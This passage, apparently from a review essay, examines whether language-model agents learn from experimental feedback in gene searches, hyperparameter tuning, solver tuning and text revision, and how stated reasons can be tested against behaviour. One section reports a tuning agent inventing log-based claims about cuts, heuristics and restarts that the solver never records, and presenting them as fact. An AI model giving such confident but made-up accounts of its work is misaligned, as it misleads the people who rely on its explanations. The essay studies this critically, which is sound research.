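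| Dataset | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, permuted | Llama-3.1-8B, true | Llama-3.1-8B, permuted | Qwen-2-7B, true | Qwen-2-7B, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 39.4 | 37.0 | 33.2 | 29.0 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 26.2 | 32.4 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 32.4 | 31.6 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 26.4 | 24.2 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 43.6 | 45.0 | 26.0 | 35.4 |

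True feedback led to more hits than permuted feedback in six of the 15 comparisons and fewer in nine. Claude averaged 53.1 hits with true feedback and 54.1 with permuted feedback. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the models choose genes from prior knowledge and do not adapt to results. Claude's prior knowledge was clearly useful, because Claude found 57.6 hits on IL2 with permuted feedback, while a random choice of 640 genes would contain about 23.

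The small models are a poor guide to how stronger models use their results. With true feedback, Qwen found fewer hits on each of the other four datasets than the roughly 32 expected from random choice, so it couldn't do the task at all.

Five runs per condition also leave room for a real effect. If single runs had a standard deviation of 5 hits, the 95 per cent interval around a difference between two averages would extend about 7 hits either way. On IL2, that would allow a true gain of about nine hits, or 15 per cent. The differences for Claude point both ways, so a large and consistent benefit is unlikely, but a modest one could easily have escaped notice. (It is also unclear which Claude model this was, because the paper's introduction lists Claude 4 Sonnet and its results table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

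Gupta and colleagues also compared the agent with classical methods, which beat it on some datasets and lost on others, although the paper reports that they won consistently. They gave a Gaussian process and Linear UCB each small model's internal numerical representations of genes. Linear UCB fits a linear model and favours high or uncertain predictions. With Llama's representations, the Gaussian process found 147.8 hits on IL2, compared with the agent's 39.4, but 23 on IFNG, compared with the agent's 44. On Sanchez Down, the Llama agent beat both methods. The Gaussian process also has the same five scores for Llama and Qwen, which is odd if it used different representations for each.

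Genes are also a difficult case for any method that learns from results, because they are discrete and have no natural order. With a numeric setting such as a learning rate, the error at 0.4 helps to predict the error at 0.41, so a method can fit a curve to the results without any information about what the setting does. A hit on one gene helps to predict whether another will be a hit only if the method has information about what the two genes have in common. So even a firm negative result on genes wouldn't show that models ignore the scores when they tune a learning rate.

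### Gene experiments with newer models

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues at the company Owkin repeated the test with a newer model and many more runs in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026). They used an existing collection of microscope images of cells in which about 8,000 genes had been knocked out one at a time. In each search, the agent looked for knockouts that changed one image feature, such as the brightness of the nucleus under a particular stain, at a significance level of 0.05. The agent picked 100 genes in each of ten rounds, and the researchers ran every condition ten times on each of ten features.

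| Method | Mean hits |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Gaussian process | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, permuted results | 18.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no results | 20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true results | 29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, true results plus further image data and a running list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

The agent that saw no results did about as well as the Gaussian process that learned from them, so its prior knowledge alone would have looked like competent optimisation. Showing the agent true results added 8.9 hits, with gains on all ten features. True results beat permuted results by 10.9 hits (p = 0.003, treating the ten features, not the hundred runs, as the independent observations).

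False results also hurt the agent on the three features where random choice found the fewest hits. With permuted feedback, it found 26 to 41 per cent fewer hits there than with no feedback, which could not have happened if it had ignored the labels. Wainrib and colleagues explain both effects by how the agent follows up a hit. Many proteins work in complexes of several parts, and when one part turns out to matter, the agent asks for the genes behind the other parts. This works well when the hit is real, but a false hit leads the agent to use its budget on the wrong family of genes.

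However, the harness did some of this analysis for the model. Related genes often have similar names, and after each round the harness added the five most common gene-name prefixes among the hits to the prompt. The instructions also told the model to favour genes with similar names and genes from the same complex. The experiment therefore shows that the agent as a whole used its results, but not how much of the pattern the model would have found in the raw list.

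The previous version, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gained much less from the same feedback, going from 20.1 hits to 21.8. The 99 per cent interval for that gain runs from −2.0 to 6.4. But Sonnet 4.5 had trouble following instructions. With feedback, about 45 per cent of the genes it proposed were real genes that were missing from the experiment's list, and the harness replaced them with random ones. The model could therefore have interpreted the results correctly and still gained little. It did improve on one feature, from 21.1 hits to 31.4. Wainrib and colleagues conclude that a model must be capable enough before feedback helps, though they acknowledge that the upgrade changed several abilities and that they tested only two models, both from the same company.

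*Biology-in-the-loop*, a 2026 Genentech paper by Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, tested a wider range of models on 20 gene-disruption experiments, again with ten rounds of 100 genes. It hid the hit labels instead of permuting them, so the model saw which genes it had tried but not which were hits. The score is the number of hits divided by the number expected from random choice, with a penalty for invalid or missing picks. The last column below gives the share of each model's advantage over random choice that disappeared without the labels.

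| Model | With labels | Without labels | Share due to labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 11% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 20% |

All five models performed better with the labels, but they achieved most of their performance without them. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.6 in the Owkin experiment gives 49 per cent. The figures for Opus and Kimi may be slightly too low, because both filled fewer of their 1,000 slots with usable genes when they were given the labels.

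The labels contained more information than these models extracted. Edwards and colleagues trained a small network, AssayFormer, on 1,349 earlier experiments to choose the next batch from the results. It initially scored lower than the language models but kept improving after they levelled off. When Gemini chose the first three batches and AssayFormer the other seven, the score rose from 4.71 to 5.67. AssayFormer also uses knowledge from those earlier experiments, so its lead doesn't come only from using the current results better.

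### A test on numerical settings

Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, ran the test on the tuning of training settings. They started with a neural operator, a network that predicts how a quantity such as fluid velocity changes under a differential equation. The network had learned one version of the equation, and the tuner had 20 trials to find settings that would adapt it to a different one. In some tasks only a parameter changed, such as the fluid's viscosity. In others the network had to switch between the advection equation, in which a shape moves at constant speed, and Burgers' equation, in which the shape also steepens and spreads.

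Each configuration had 12 coordinates. Eight were numbers: a base learning rate, multipliers on that rate for four parts of the network, the weight decay, and the weights of two physics-based penalties. The other four were choices from a list: the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the loss function, and the rollout length (the number of steps ahead that the network predicts in training). The tuner was DeepSeek-V4-Pro at its maximum reasoning effort. At each trial it wrote three configurations, and the harness ran the one closest to the other two.

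The model ended with a lower test error than random search in all 36 runs and than TPE in 35. Language models did much worse in most of the earlier comparisons, several of which were run with reasoning switched off. But TPE received only configurations and scores, while the model also received the training curves and a description of the equation, so the final errors don't show which of these the model used.

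#### What the model knew before the first score

Prior knowledge helped the model a good deal. The model made its first proposal before it saw any score, and the median first proposal had a lower error than 91.7 per cent of the random configurations for the same task. Random search needs about eight draws for an even chance of doing that well, since 0.917⁸ is about 0.5. No method started from a fixed default, so this differs from the effect Rodrigues and colleagues found.

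Chan and Mora Jimenez then checked whether the prior depended on the problem. They asked for 90 first proposals with a description of the advection equation, 90 with a description of Burgers' equation and 90 with neither, leaving the task unchanged. The median learning rate was 0.001 with the advection text and 0.0005 in the other two conditions. The model chose 0.001 in 80 per cent of proposals with the advection text, 39 per cent with the Burgers' text and 40 per cent with no description.

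Of the 12 coordinates, only the learning rate had a detectable change. The first proposals were therefore probably good mostly because of general knowledge about fine-tuning networks, rather than knowledge about these equations.

#### How far a proposal moves

To measure the effect of the scores, Chan and Mora Jimenez needed a number for the difference between two configurations *a* and *a*′. They call it the action distance:

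*d*(*a*, *a*′) = (1/12) × (Σ |*ā*ⱼ − *ā*′ⱼ| + *m*)

The sum runs over the eight numerical coordinates, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *m* is the number of list choices that differ. The learning rate is rescaled logarithmically, and its range of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² spans three powers of ten. Halving the learning rate moves it by 0.30 powers of ten, which is 0.10 of the range. If a new proposal halves the learning rate and switches the loss function, the distance is (1 + 0.10)/12, or about 0.09.

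This measure works for comparing one edit of the prompt with another, but not for judging how much a change matters for training. Switching between two similar optimisers counts ten times as much as halving the learning rate. The same change can also have two different distances, depending on how the model writes it. Each part of the network trains at the base rate times its own multiplier, so halving the base rate has the same effect as halving all four multipliers. But halving the base rate gives a distance of 0.008, while halving the multipliers gives 0.17, because each multiplier can only range from 0.5 to 2.

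#### Reassigning the scores

In the main experiment, Chan and Mora Jimenez replayed decisions from the 18 runs in which the equation stayed the same and only a parameter changed. They picked one early, one middle and one late decision from each run, rebuilt each prompt and reassigned the validation scores among the configurations in the history. They then asked for the next proposal and measured its distance from the original one.

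A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and any edit to the prompt might change its answers. The notation control accounts for this by keeping every score with its own configuration but writing it differently, for example 1.29e-2 instead of 0.0129. These edits changed more characters than reassigning the scores did, but they changed the proposals no more than repeating the original prompt did.

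Reassigning the scores moved the next proposal 0.085 further than the notation control did (95 per cent interval 0.073 to 0.108). This is about the distance added by changing one list choice (0.083). The effect was positive in all 18 runs. The significance test treated each of the six tasks as one unit, and all six were positive, which gives p = 1/64, the smallest value possible with six tasks.

Reassigning scores changed the proposals even when Chan and Mora Jimenez moved each score together with its training curves. The proposals shifted by 0.080 more than they did when the model answered the original prompt again. The effect was therefore not due only to mismatches between scores and curves that made the history look inconsistent.

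Reassigning the scores changed the model's choices for some coordinates far more than for others. The rollout length differed from the original proposal 49.6 per cent of the time with reassigned scores, compared with 14.4 per cent when the model answered the original prompt again. The loss function differed 40.4 per cent of the time, compared with 15.9 per cent. The choice of optimiser hardly changed (7.8 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent).

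Two configurations drawn uniformly at random from these ranges would be about 0.44 apart on average, so completely scrambling the evidence added about a fifth of that distance. Much of each proposal apparently stays the same whatever the scores are, though some of it perhaps should. Measuring how far TPE's proposals move on the same scrambled histories would give a useful comparison.

Chan and Mora Jimenez caution that although the model's choices depend on the scores, this doesn't show that it responds rationally or that its response lowers the final error. They didn't continue any search from a scrambled history, and they tested one model on two fairly simple equations. A model could also pass the test by following a crude rule. For example, the prompt reports how much the latest trial improved on earlier ones, so a model that changed direction after every disappointing trial and ignored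 the rest of the history would also react to reassigned scores.

### Staying close to the best result

In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested how models use scores when they have little other information. They gave three models mathematical functions to optimise, and the prompts did not name the functions but gave only the allowed range and the history. In one test, the history held ten random points on a simple bowl-shaped function, and the model had to propose five more. Its next proposal was always nearer to the best point so far than to the latest one. Even when the prompt told models to act as Bayesian optimisers, they kept refining the best point.

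That behaviour depends on the measurements, since a different best point would lead to a different proposal, but it uses very little of the information in them. On 100 two-variable problems based on physical systems, the models explored an average of 22 per cent of the search area in 50 trials, while CMA-ES explored 71 per cent. CMA-ES found the better result on 60 of the problems.

The models beat CMA-ES on 82 of 100 functions of another kind. These functions had many good local minima, so following one promising direction was usually enough. The paper's summary omits this result and says that language models underperform classical methods on unknown functions. That summary does agree with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose models scored lower on average than random search on test functions with no familiar meaning.

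Redko and colleagues trace the weakness to a difference in design. A classical optimiser updates its state after every trial, while a language model's weights stay fixed, so new results can change the model's input but not how the model interprets it. I don't think this argument settles much on its own, because a Gaussian process also follows fixed rules for turning a history into a proposal.

A language model's internal state is only a summary of the results so far. Only experiments can show whether the model's fixed way of processing that history is good enough.

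Their experiments on program code better support the related claim that using feedback itself takes prior knowledge. Models wrote small programs for graphics processors and revised them after reading error messages and timings. Over successive revisions, the number of correct programs generally rose in CUDA, a widely used language, but fell in TVM IR, a much rarer one. An error message is of little use to a model that doesn't know the language well enough to fix the error. The same applies to the gene experiments, where a hit in a protein complex helps only a model that knows the other members.

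### One recommendation or many

If a model learns from its measurements, asking it again after each new batch should work better than asking it once. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?*, Zeng and Luo (2026) tested this on 36 existing datasets of protein measurements. Claude Opus 5 adjusted the settings of a statistical model that predicts how well mutated proteins work, and chose how to select the next proteins to measure. Each search began with 96 measurements, the capacity of a standard laboratory plate, and added 96 more in each of six rounds.

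In one condition, the language model revised the settings every round. In another, it made a single recommendation in the first round, and after that the harness only retrained the predictor as new measurements arrived. Compared with the single recommendation, repeated advice changed the accuracy of the predicted ranking by −0.011 on a transformed correlation scale (95 per cent interval −0.028 to 0.007). The share of the best proteins that the predictor found was 0.391 with repeated advice and 0.390 with one recommendation.

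The single recommendation already drew on the first 96 measurements, so this isn't a test of prior knowledge alone. It also doesn't prove that later feedback is worthless, because the interval extends beyond 0.02, which Zeng and Luo had set as the largest difference they would treat as negligible in their main comparison. The language model's edits improved the ranking when the harness chose the proteins at random, but the researchers didn't run a single-recommendation version of that condition.

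Their harness kept most kinds of edit only if they improved the predictor on the measurements collected so far. The measurements can therefore improve the result even if the model ignores them, because they filter its suggestions.

### Why the results differ

Differences in model strength probably explain part of the disagreement. The clearest negative results come from 2024 models, and every 2026 model that Edwards and colleagues tested without labels did worse. But Wainrib and colleagues changed much more than the model. Their agent had ten rounds, so results could influence nine batches, compared with four in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. It also tested about 12.5 per cent of the available genes, compared with about 3.5 per cent, and received the prefix counts. Running Sonnet 4.6 on the older datasets with the older prompt would show how much of the difference is due to the model.

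Differences in the prompts may also explain why feedback mattered so much more at Owkin than at Genentech. Owkin told the model to follow up its hits, while Genentech asked for a bare list of genes and told the model to use only its knowledge of biology. The experiments also used different biological data, and some data contain more families of related hits to exploit. Neither experiment varied the prompt and the data separately.

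The evidence on numerical tuning lacks a full search on permuted scores. Chan and Mora Jimenez show that the scores change what a model proposes next and that the model ends with good settings, but they don't show that the scores led to those settings. Their model might have done nearly as well by varying its first guess 19 times without using any scores.

The same doubt applies to agents that carry lessons over from earlier work. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of such agents to test whether their decisions depended on it. A tuning agent that writes "values above 0.8 hurt" in its notes may not use that note in its next proposal, and the only way to tell is to change the note and see whether the proposal changes.

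## What mistakes do models make when they reason from measurements?

A model that uses its measurements can still misread a number, treat noise as an improvement, credit the wrong setting for a gain, or move a setting the wrong way or too far. An early mistake carries through to later steps, so a model that misreads the log can reason correctly from there and still make a bad proposal.

### Misreading the log

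The most detailed evidence on misreading comes from *Beyond the Black Box* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which tuned a solver for mixed-integer programs. Such a solver minimises a quantity, called the objective, in problems where some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries on each route. It splits the problem into smaller ones, called nodes, and tracks the lowest objective found so far and a lower bound that no solution can beat. The search ends when the two meet. The solver's settings control, among other things, how much effort it puts into cuts (extra constraints that raise the bound) and heuristics (quick methods of finding good solutions).

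Before building their tuning system, APEC, Luo and colleagues studied how an agent used the solver's raw logs. After each trial, the agent received the speedup and could open the log, which may contain hundreds of rows of figures. The researchers collected 699 tuning runs on 150 problems, read 283 in full, searched the other 416, and checked each case they reported against the original records. The table lists some of the errors they found.

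| What the agent concluded | What had happened |
|---|---|
| The best solution has a cost of 1896 | The cost was 0, and 1896 came from a column that counts variables still breaking the whole-number rule |
| The solver found its first solution at 166 s | It had one at 5.67 s |
| The run finished at 20.96 s, when the gap was 0.000% | The run ended at 90.22 s |
| The new settings are faster, because nodes fell from 488 to 9 | Solving time rose from 89.92 s to 122.86 s |
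| The search tree shrank from 31.5 million nodes to 11.6 million | The smaller count came from a run that hit its time limit |
| An unfinished run allows no conclusion | It was still going at 75.12 s, while another configuration had finished in 32.56 s |

Some mistakes are simple slips, such as reading the wrong column. Others happen because the model misunderstands what a number means. For example, the agent treated one unfinished run as complete and another as worthless. An unfinished run gives a lower bound on the solving time, which is often enough to reject a configuration.

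In one case, the agent read the solver's gap correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The gap is the difference between the objective value of the best solution found so far and the lower bound, divided by that objective value. After one second the gap was 99.82 per cent, and the agent proposed stronger cuts to raise the bound. But the bound was already 318, which turned out to be the optimal value. The gap was large because the best solution so far had a value of 178,153, and it closed at 27.95 seconds, when the solver found a solution with a value of 318.

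The agent also made claims about the number of cuts, the time spent on heuristics and restarts of the search, none of which this solver logs. It counted certain progress rows as rounds of cuts, attributed the time between two rows to heuristics, and inferred a restart from a drop in the number of open nodes. Someone who read only the agent's explanation would have no reason to suspect that these claims were guesses.

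The agent opened about one log per trial, so it wasn't simply ignoring the logs. Luo and colleagues give examples of recurring errors but don't report what share of the agent's readings were wrong.

Language models also commonly misinterpret or hallucinate about specialised metrics from neural-network training, according to Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *LLMZERO*. Their agent tunes the reinforcement learning of language models, in which a model practises a task and receives rewards for good answers. One metric from this training is the KL divergence, which shows how far the model has moved from a reference version of itself. Fang and colleagues added human-written descriptions of such metrics to the agent's prompt, but they didn't count the errors or test the agent without the descriptions.

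With the descriptions in place, the agent seems to have read its metrics well. Fang and colleagues took the best sequence of training phases for each of four tasks, compared every observation in the agent's diagnoses with the recorded metrics, and found them all correct. The error rate over all its diagnoses could be higher, because an agent that misreads its metrics is less likely to produce a winning sequence.

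### Letting ordinary code read the log

Luo and colleagues address this by using ordinary code, rather than the model, to extract figures from the log. In APEC, the code turns each log into a profile of 126 named fields, such as the time of the first solution or the average time per node. It applies the same definitions to every run, so the model no longer has to decide where one phase of the search ends and the next begins.

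Most fields also carry two labels. A provenance label shows the model where a value came from, for example whether the solver printed it or the code estimated it from the times of nearby rows. A comparability label shows whether the model can compare the value with the same field from another run. The profile marks missing values as missing and never records them as zero.

One example shows how the labels work. The first row of the log appears at 0.08 seconds, the first tree search row at 1.45 seconds, and the run ends at 47.89 seconds. The code therefore estimates the tree search time as 46.44 seconds and labels it an approximation. If the log had stopped at 10.07 seconds, the tree search time would be "at least 8.62 seconds", which the model could use only as a lower bound. The time of the first solution, 0.09 seconds, would still be a complete measurement.

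A second profile describes the problem itself and can rule out some ideas before a trial. In one trial in the pilot study, the agent changed two settings to exploit what it took to be a large set of interchangeable variables. When Luo and colleagues later ran their code on the same problem, it distinguished all 15,085 variables, so no two were interchangeable.

They compared the full system with a version that had raw logs and a command line, on 187 problems that the solver could already solve with its default settings. The full system made the solver 1.80 times as fast as the default, and the raw-log version made it 1.62 times as fast. The full system chose the clearly faster configuration on 86 problems, and the raw-log version did so on 57. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 2 per cent of the time.

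The profiles therefore probably help, but an agent that has to read raw logs can still tune the solver well. The harness measures every candidate and keeps the fastest, so a misreading usually wastes a trial without making the final configuration worse. A misreading does more harm to anyone who uses the agent's explanations to learn about the solver.

### Treating noise as an improvement

A model can read a measurement correctly and still be misled if the measurement is noisy. Another tuner in the same study ran one configuration ten times on one problem, and the solving times ranged from 61.7 to 67.5 seconds, a spread of about 9 per cent. APEC runs each candidate only once and accepts it as the new best if it is 2 per cent faster, so on a problem this noisy it can easily accept a candidate that changes nothing.

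Choosing the best of many results makes the problem worse. Suppose five equally good configurations each get one run. On average, the best score will be 1.16 standard deviations better than the configurations' true value. With 20 configurations, it will be 1.87 standard deviations better. With the noise of 0.05 in the earlier invented table, the best of 20 equally good configurations would appear to reduce the error by 0.09. If a model attributed that reduction to the configuration's settings, it would be wrong, because the reduction comes entirely from noise.

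APEC can catch some of these cases because its code checks whether two runs followed the same path through the search, as far as the log shows. On a problem called anonymous_33, six trials with different settings followed the same path and took between 36.3 and 38.1 seconds. The settings that differed had no visible effect, so the differences in time were probably noise. The final configuration was still the 36.3-second one, so it includes a change with no visible benefit.

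The check doesn't work when a change sends the solver down a different path. Reordering the rows of a problem can do this and make the solver much faster or slower, even though the problem is mathematically the same. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that one run isn't enough to tell this kind of luck from a real improvement. They suggest repeating the run on reordered copies of the problem, which would use more of the budget.

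Older experiments suggest that models also weigh noisy outcomes in biased ways. In these experiments, a model chooses repeatedly between a few options with uncertain payoffs and sees the results. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) found in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* that models tend to value an outcome by how it compares with the alternatives, not by its absolute size.

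This bias could affect tuning. Suppose one batch compares setting A, with an error of 0.60, to B, with 0.70, and another compares C, with 0.50, to D, with 0.45. A learner with a strong relative bias may prefer A to C because A was the better setting in its batch, even though C has the lower error. Hayes and colleagues found that adding explicit comparisons to the prompt improved choices within the original sets but worsened choices between new combinations. A harness that labels each result "better" or "worse" than the last might have a similar effect, though their experiments did not test this.

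*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) found that models gave too much weight to the most recent outcomes. In a tuning loop, this bias could lead a model to abandon a good setting after one unlucky run. Both studies used simple choice tasks and models well behind today's best, so current tuning agents may not have these biases, but they are worth testing for.

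### Crediting the wrong change

When a trial changes several settings, its result shows only their combined effect. Separating the effects of three settings takes four runs, including the starting configuration, if the effects add up, and all eight combinations if the settings may interact.

The trials on anonymous_33 show that a combined result can mislead. The default settings failed to solve this problem in 1,800 seconds. The agent first switched to a different algorithm for the subproblems, which solved it in 1,475.9 seconds. It then set cuts to their most aggressive level, and the time fell to 484.5 seconds. The agent could easily have concluded that stronger cuts help and looked for similar changes.

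But that setting controls both the cuts the solver makes before the tree search (root cuts) and those it makes during the search (tree cuts). The agent predicted that root cuts alone would give about 485 seconds if they were responsible for the gain, then tested the two kinds separately. The solver took 568.0 seconds with root cuts alone and 60.5 seconds with tree cuts alone. The aggressive root cuts had been offsetting most of the benefit of the tree cuts.

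The agent then restored the original algorithm for the subproblems. The run took 60.8 seconds and the search followed the same path, so the first successful change no longer made any difference. The speedup on this problem was the largest among the 50 in its group, so it illustrates the method well but not how the agent usually performs.

Fang and colleagues favour the opposite approach and have their agent change several settings together. Each of their training runs takes hours, so testing settings one at a time is slow. They also argue that some changes belong together. For example, a higher learning rate can help a stalled run improve again, while a stronger penalty on KL divergence keeps the larger steps under control.

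When an agent changes several settings at once, nobody can tell which change worked. On a music-theory task, the agent lowered the learning rate, doubled the KL penalty and changed three other settings, and the validation score fell from 70.0 to 67.2 per cent. It then reversed several of these changes at once, and the score rose to 83.0 per cent. Fang and colleagues say the score fell because the first set of changes constrained learning too much. That may be right, but each phase continues training from a saved version of the model, so part of the rise could have come from more training.

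They also report that 11 of the 13 changes on the best paths improved the validation score. This is weak evidence that the diagnoses were correct, because the search selected those paths for their high validation scores. On another task, the validation score rose slightly after one change while the score on separate test questions fell.

A further experiment shows that good results don't require a correct diagnosis. Fang and colleagues copied the sequence of settings from the music task and used it on three other tasks, without adjusting it to the measurements from those tasks. The copied schedule did about as well as the agent's own on a chemistry task (41.3 per cent compared with 40.5) and a general science task (58.3 compared with 58.5). It did much worse on a biomedical task (36.2 compared with 42.6), where the agent's diagnoses may have helped.

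The measurements seem to help the agent overall. In a separate set of experiments, removing the diagnostic measurements and leaving only the reward lowered the average test score from 61.5 to 49.5 per cent.

### Moving the wrong way or by the wrong amount

A model can know what slowed a run down and still not know which way to change a setting. In a pilot study by Luo and colleagues, the agent turned single observations into rules, such as "many nodes, so add cuts", but the same change often had opposite effects on different problems. With less preliminary simplification, the first progress row appeared after 6.94 seconds instead of 20.95 on one problem, but after 3.18 seconds instead of 1.28 on another. Stronger heuristics cut one run from 2,869 seconds to about 40 but slowed three others.

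Researchers need a task with perfect feedback to study direction and step size separately from misreading and noise. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used text revision. In one of its three groups of tasks, a model had to write a text that had an exact number of words and included required terms. After each attempt, ordinary code reported the current length, the target, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing terms. The other two groups used rules such as placing given words at certain positions or avoiding forbidden words.

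Each of 19 models had 480 cases per group and up to eight revisions per case. Average success ranged from 17.4 per cent for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the exact-length tasks, Qwen3 32B succeeded in 30.0 per cent of cases, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 79.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0 per cent. The best models also needed the feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol met the exact-length requirements in 5.2 per cent of its first drafts, 63.0 per cent of cases after two revisions, and 96.0 per cent after four.

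The gaps between models came partly from how well they revised drafts. When Llama 3.1 8B and three other open models revised the same drafts, Llama's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher than the others'.

Jiang and colleagues then measured single editing steps. They gave ten open models the same drafts and asked them to add or cut between 1 and 50 words. If *c* is the requested change and *a* is the actual one, the edit goes the right way when *a* and *c* have the same sign. It makes the error larger when |*a* − *c*| > |*c*|, which happens if the edit goes the wrong way or changes the length by more than twice the requested amount. The shares below are calculated from the rates they report on 48 test texts.

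| Model | Right way, error no larger | Right way, but more than double | No change in length | Wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 2.6% | 28.1% | 46.2% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 73.1% | 17.0% | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 16.8% | 22.3% | 35.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-tuned | 36.0% | 11.4% | 49.8% | 2.8% |

The instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, rarely changed the length in the wrong direction. Llama's main error was overshooting. Some of these overshoots were small, since adding three words when asked for one counts as more than double. Qwen left the length unchanged half the time, even though the prompt included the exact difference from the target. Larger models were not consistently better. Qwen3 32B, for example, tended to remove too many words when shortening and add too few when lengthening.

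In 84.8 per cent of the failures on exact-length tasks, the model produced a text identical to one of its earlier drafts, much as the OPRO models proposed pairs they had already tried. When the researchers continued 144 failed cases for up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded.

Removing the earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt reduced repetition much more than it improved success. In cases where Llama 3.1 8B had been repeating itself, the share in which the next draft was new rose by 42.2 percentage points, while final success rose from 10.8 to 21.7 per cent. On some other tasks, removing the history made models more likely to repeat themselves. A tuning harness that clears the history when a model gets stuck may therefore get new proposals that are no better than the old ones.

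These results apply only partly to numerical tuning. Writing a text of an exact length is hard for language models, so a model may fail to add 12 words even when the feedback calls for it, while changing a learning rate from 0.01 to 0.005 is easy. But the feedback in this experiment included the size of the correction, which a tuning model has to work out from earlier scores. The experiment shows that a model can receive a correct measurement of its error and still fail to act on it, though the failure rates would probably be different for a learning rate.

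### Predicting a result and choosing the next trial

There is good evidence that models can find numerical patterns in a prompt. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu et al., 2024) gave models pairs of inputs and outputs and asked them to predict the output for a new input. With no extra training, GPT-4 and Claude 3 performed about as well as standard regression methods and sometimes better. On one well-known non-linear test function, Claude 3 beat both random forests and gradient boosting. Since models could already do this in 2024, an inability to relate numbers to each other probably doesn't explain failures at tuning.

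But predicting a result is a different task from choosing the next trial. In regression, the model is given the data points and does well if its predictions are close on average, whereas a tuner has to choose its own data points. If it tries only values near its current best, it can miss a better region elsewhere, even if its predictions for the values it tries are accurate.

A tuner also has to estimate how uncertain its predictions are, because a trial with a worse predicted result can be more useful if that prediction is much less certain, as in the earlier example of expected improvement.

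A model that is good at regression can still search badly if it always tests the point it predicts will score best. The models that Redko and colleagues tested did something similar when they kept proposing points near the best one so far. One remedy is to have the language model predict the scores and use a formula such as expected improvement to choose the next trial, though this still depends on good predictions. LLAMBO takes this approach, but in the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues it did about as well as random search.

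## How can a stated reason be tested against behaviour?

The log of a run is enough to catch many of the mistakes described so far, because it contains the numbers that the model misread. But it can't show whether a correctly stated reason affected the proposal. To find that out, researchers change the input and see how this affects the decision and its explanation. Most of these tests come from question answering and text classification, where the decision is one of a few labels, so they need some adapting to test a model's choice of learning rate.

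### Checking a claim against the record

Evidential support is the easier property to test. The checker splits a rationale into separate claims and compares each with the log. Suppose a model describes the invented four-trial table by writing, "error rose from 0.41 at 0.4 to 0.58 at 0.8 because the larger setting is unstable." A short program can confirm the two quoted errors. To decide whether the rise is real, the checker also needs an estimate of the noise between runs. Checking the claim about instability requires evidence outside the table, such as a loss curve or another run.

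The record can support a claim, contradict it, or be insufficient to decide it, and the checker should report these three outcomes separately. Otherwise a model that writes only vague claims will look accurate because nothing contradicts them.

### Changing one input

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual form of the counterfactual test in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They trained T5-base, a small language model, to give both a label and an explanation. In one task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The test inserts a word or short phrase into the input and runs the model again. If the label changes but the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted words, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful.

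In one case, the first sentence described a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered that the second could be true or false given the first, because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the second sentence, the model answered that the two sentences contradicted each other. That answer is reasonable because the suit is black, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person."

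The test found unfaithful explanations for up to 37 per cent of the inputs in this task and up to 59 per cent in a task with common-sense questions. These aren't rates of unfaithfulness in ordinary use, because an input was counted if any one of many insertions exposed a failure. For each input, a trained editor tried four insertions at each of four positions, and a random method tried another 16. If each insertion had an independent 4 per cent chance of exposing a failure, 16 attempts would find one for 48 per cent of inputs. The result depends heavily on how thoroughly the researchers search, and Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading it as an overall estimate.

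They also note that an inserted word can act indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input. They expect this to be rare and argue that the explanation should mention the word anyway. It may be more common in tuning, where a very good new score can change a proposal mainly by making an older score look poor. A rationale that mentions only the older score is then incomplete but not made up.

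A second test in the same paper checks whether the stated reasons are sufficient. The researchers built a new input from the explanation alone and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. On a task where the model had to spot which of two sentences defied common sense, between 23 and 40 per cent of explanations failed, depending on how they had trained the model.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which applies the counterfactual test, points out that the test is inconclusive when an insertion leaves the label unchanged. Most insertions do, so most of the test's data can't be used.

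### Why counting mentions is not enough

A model can pass the counterfactual test every time by repeating its whole input in every explanation, because the explanation will always include the inserted word. But such an explanation doesn't show which words affected the decision. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures whether explanations mention inserted words that changed a decision more often than those that didn't.

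The numbers in this table are invented. A researcher makes 100 changes to a model's inputs and records what happens.

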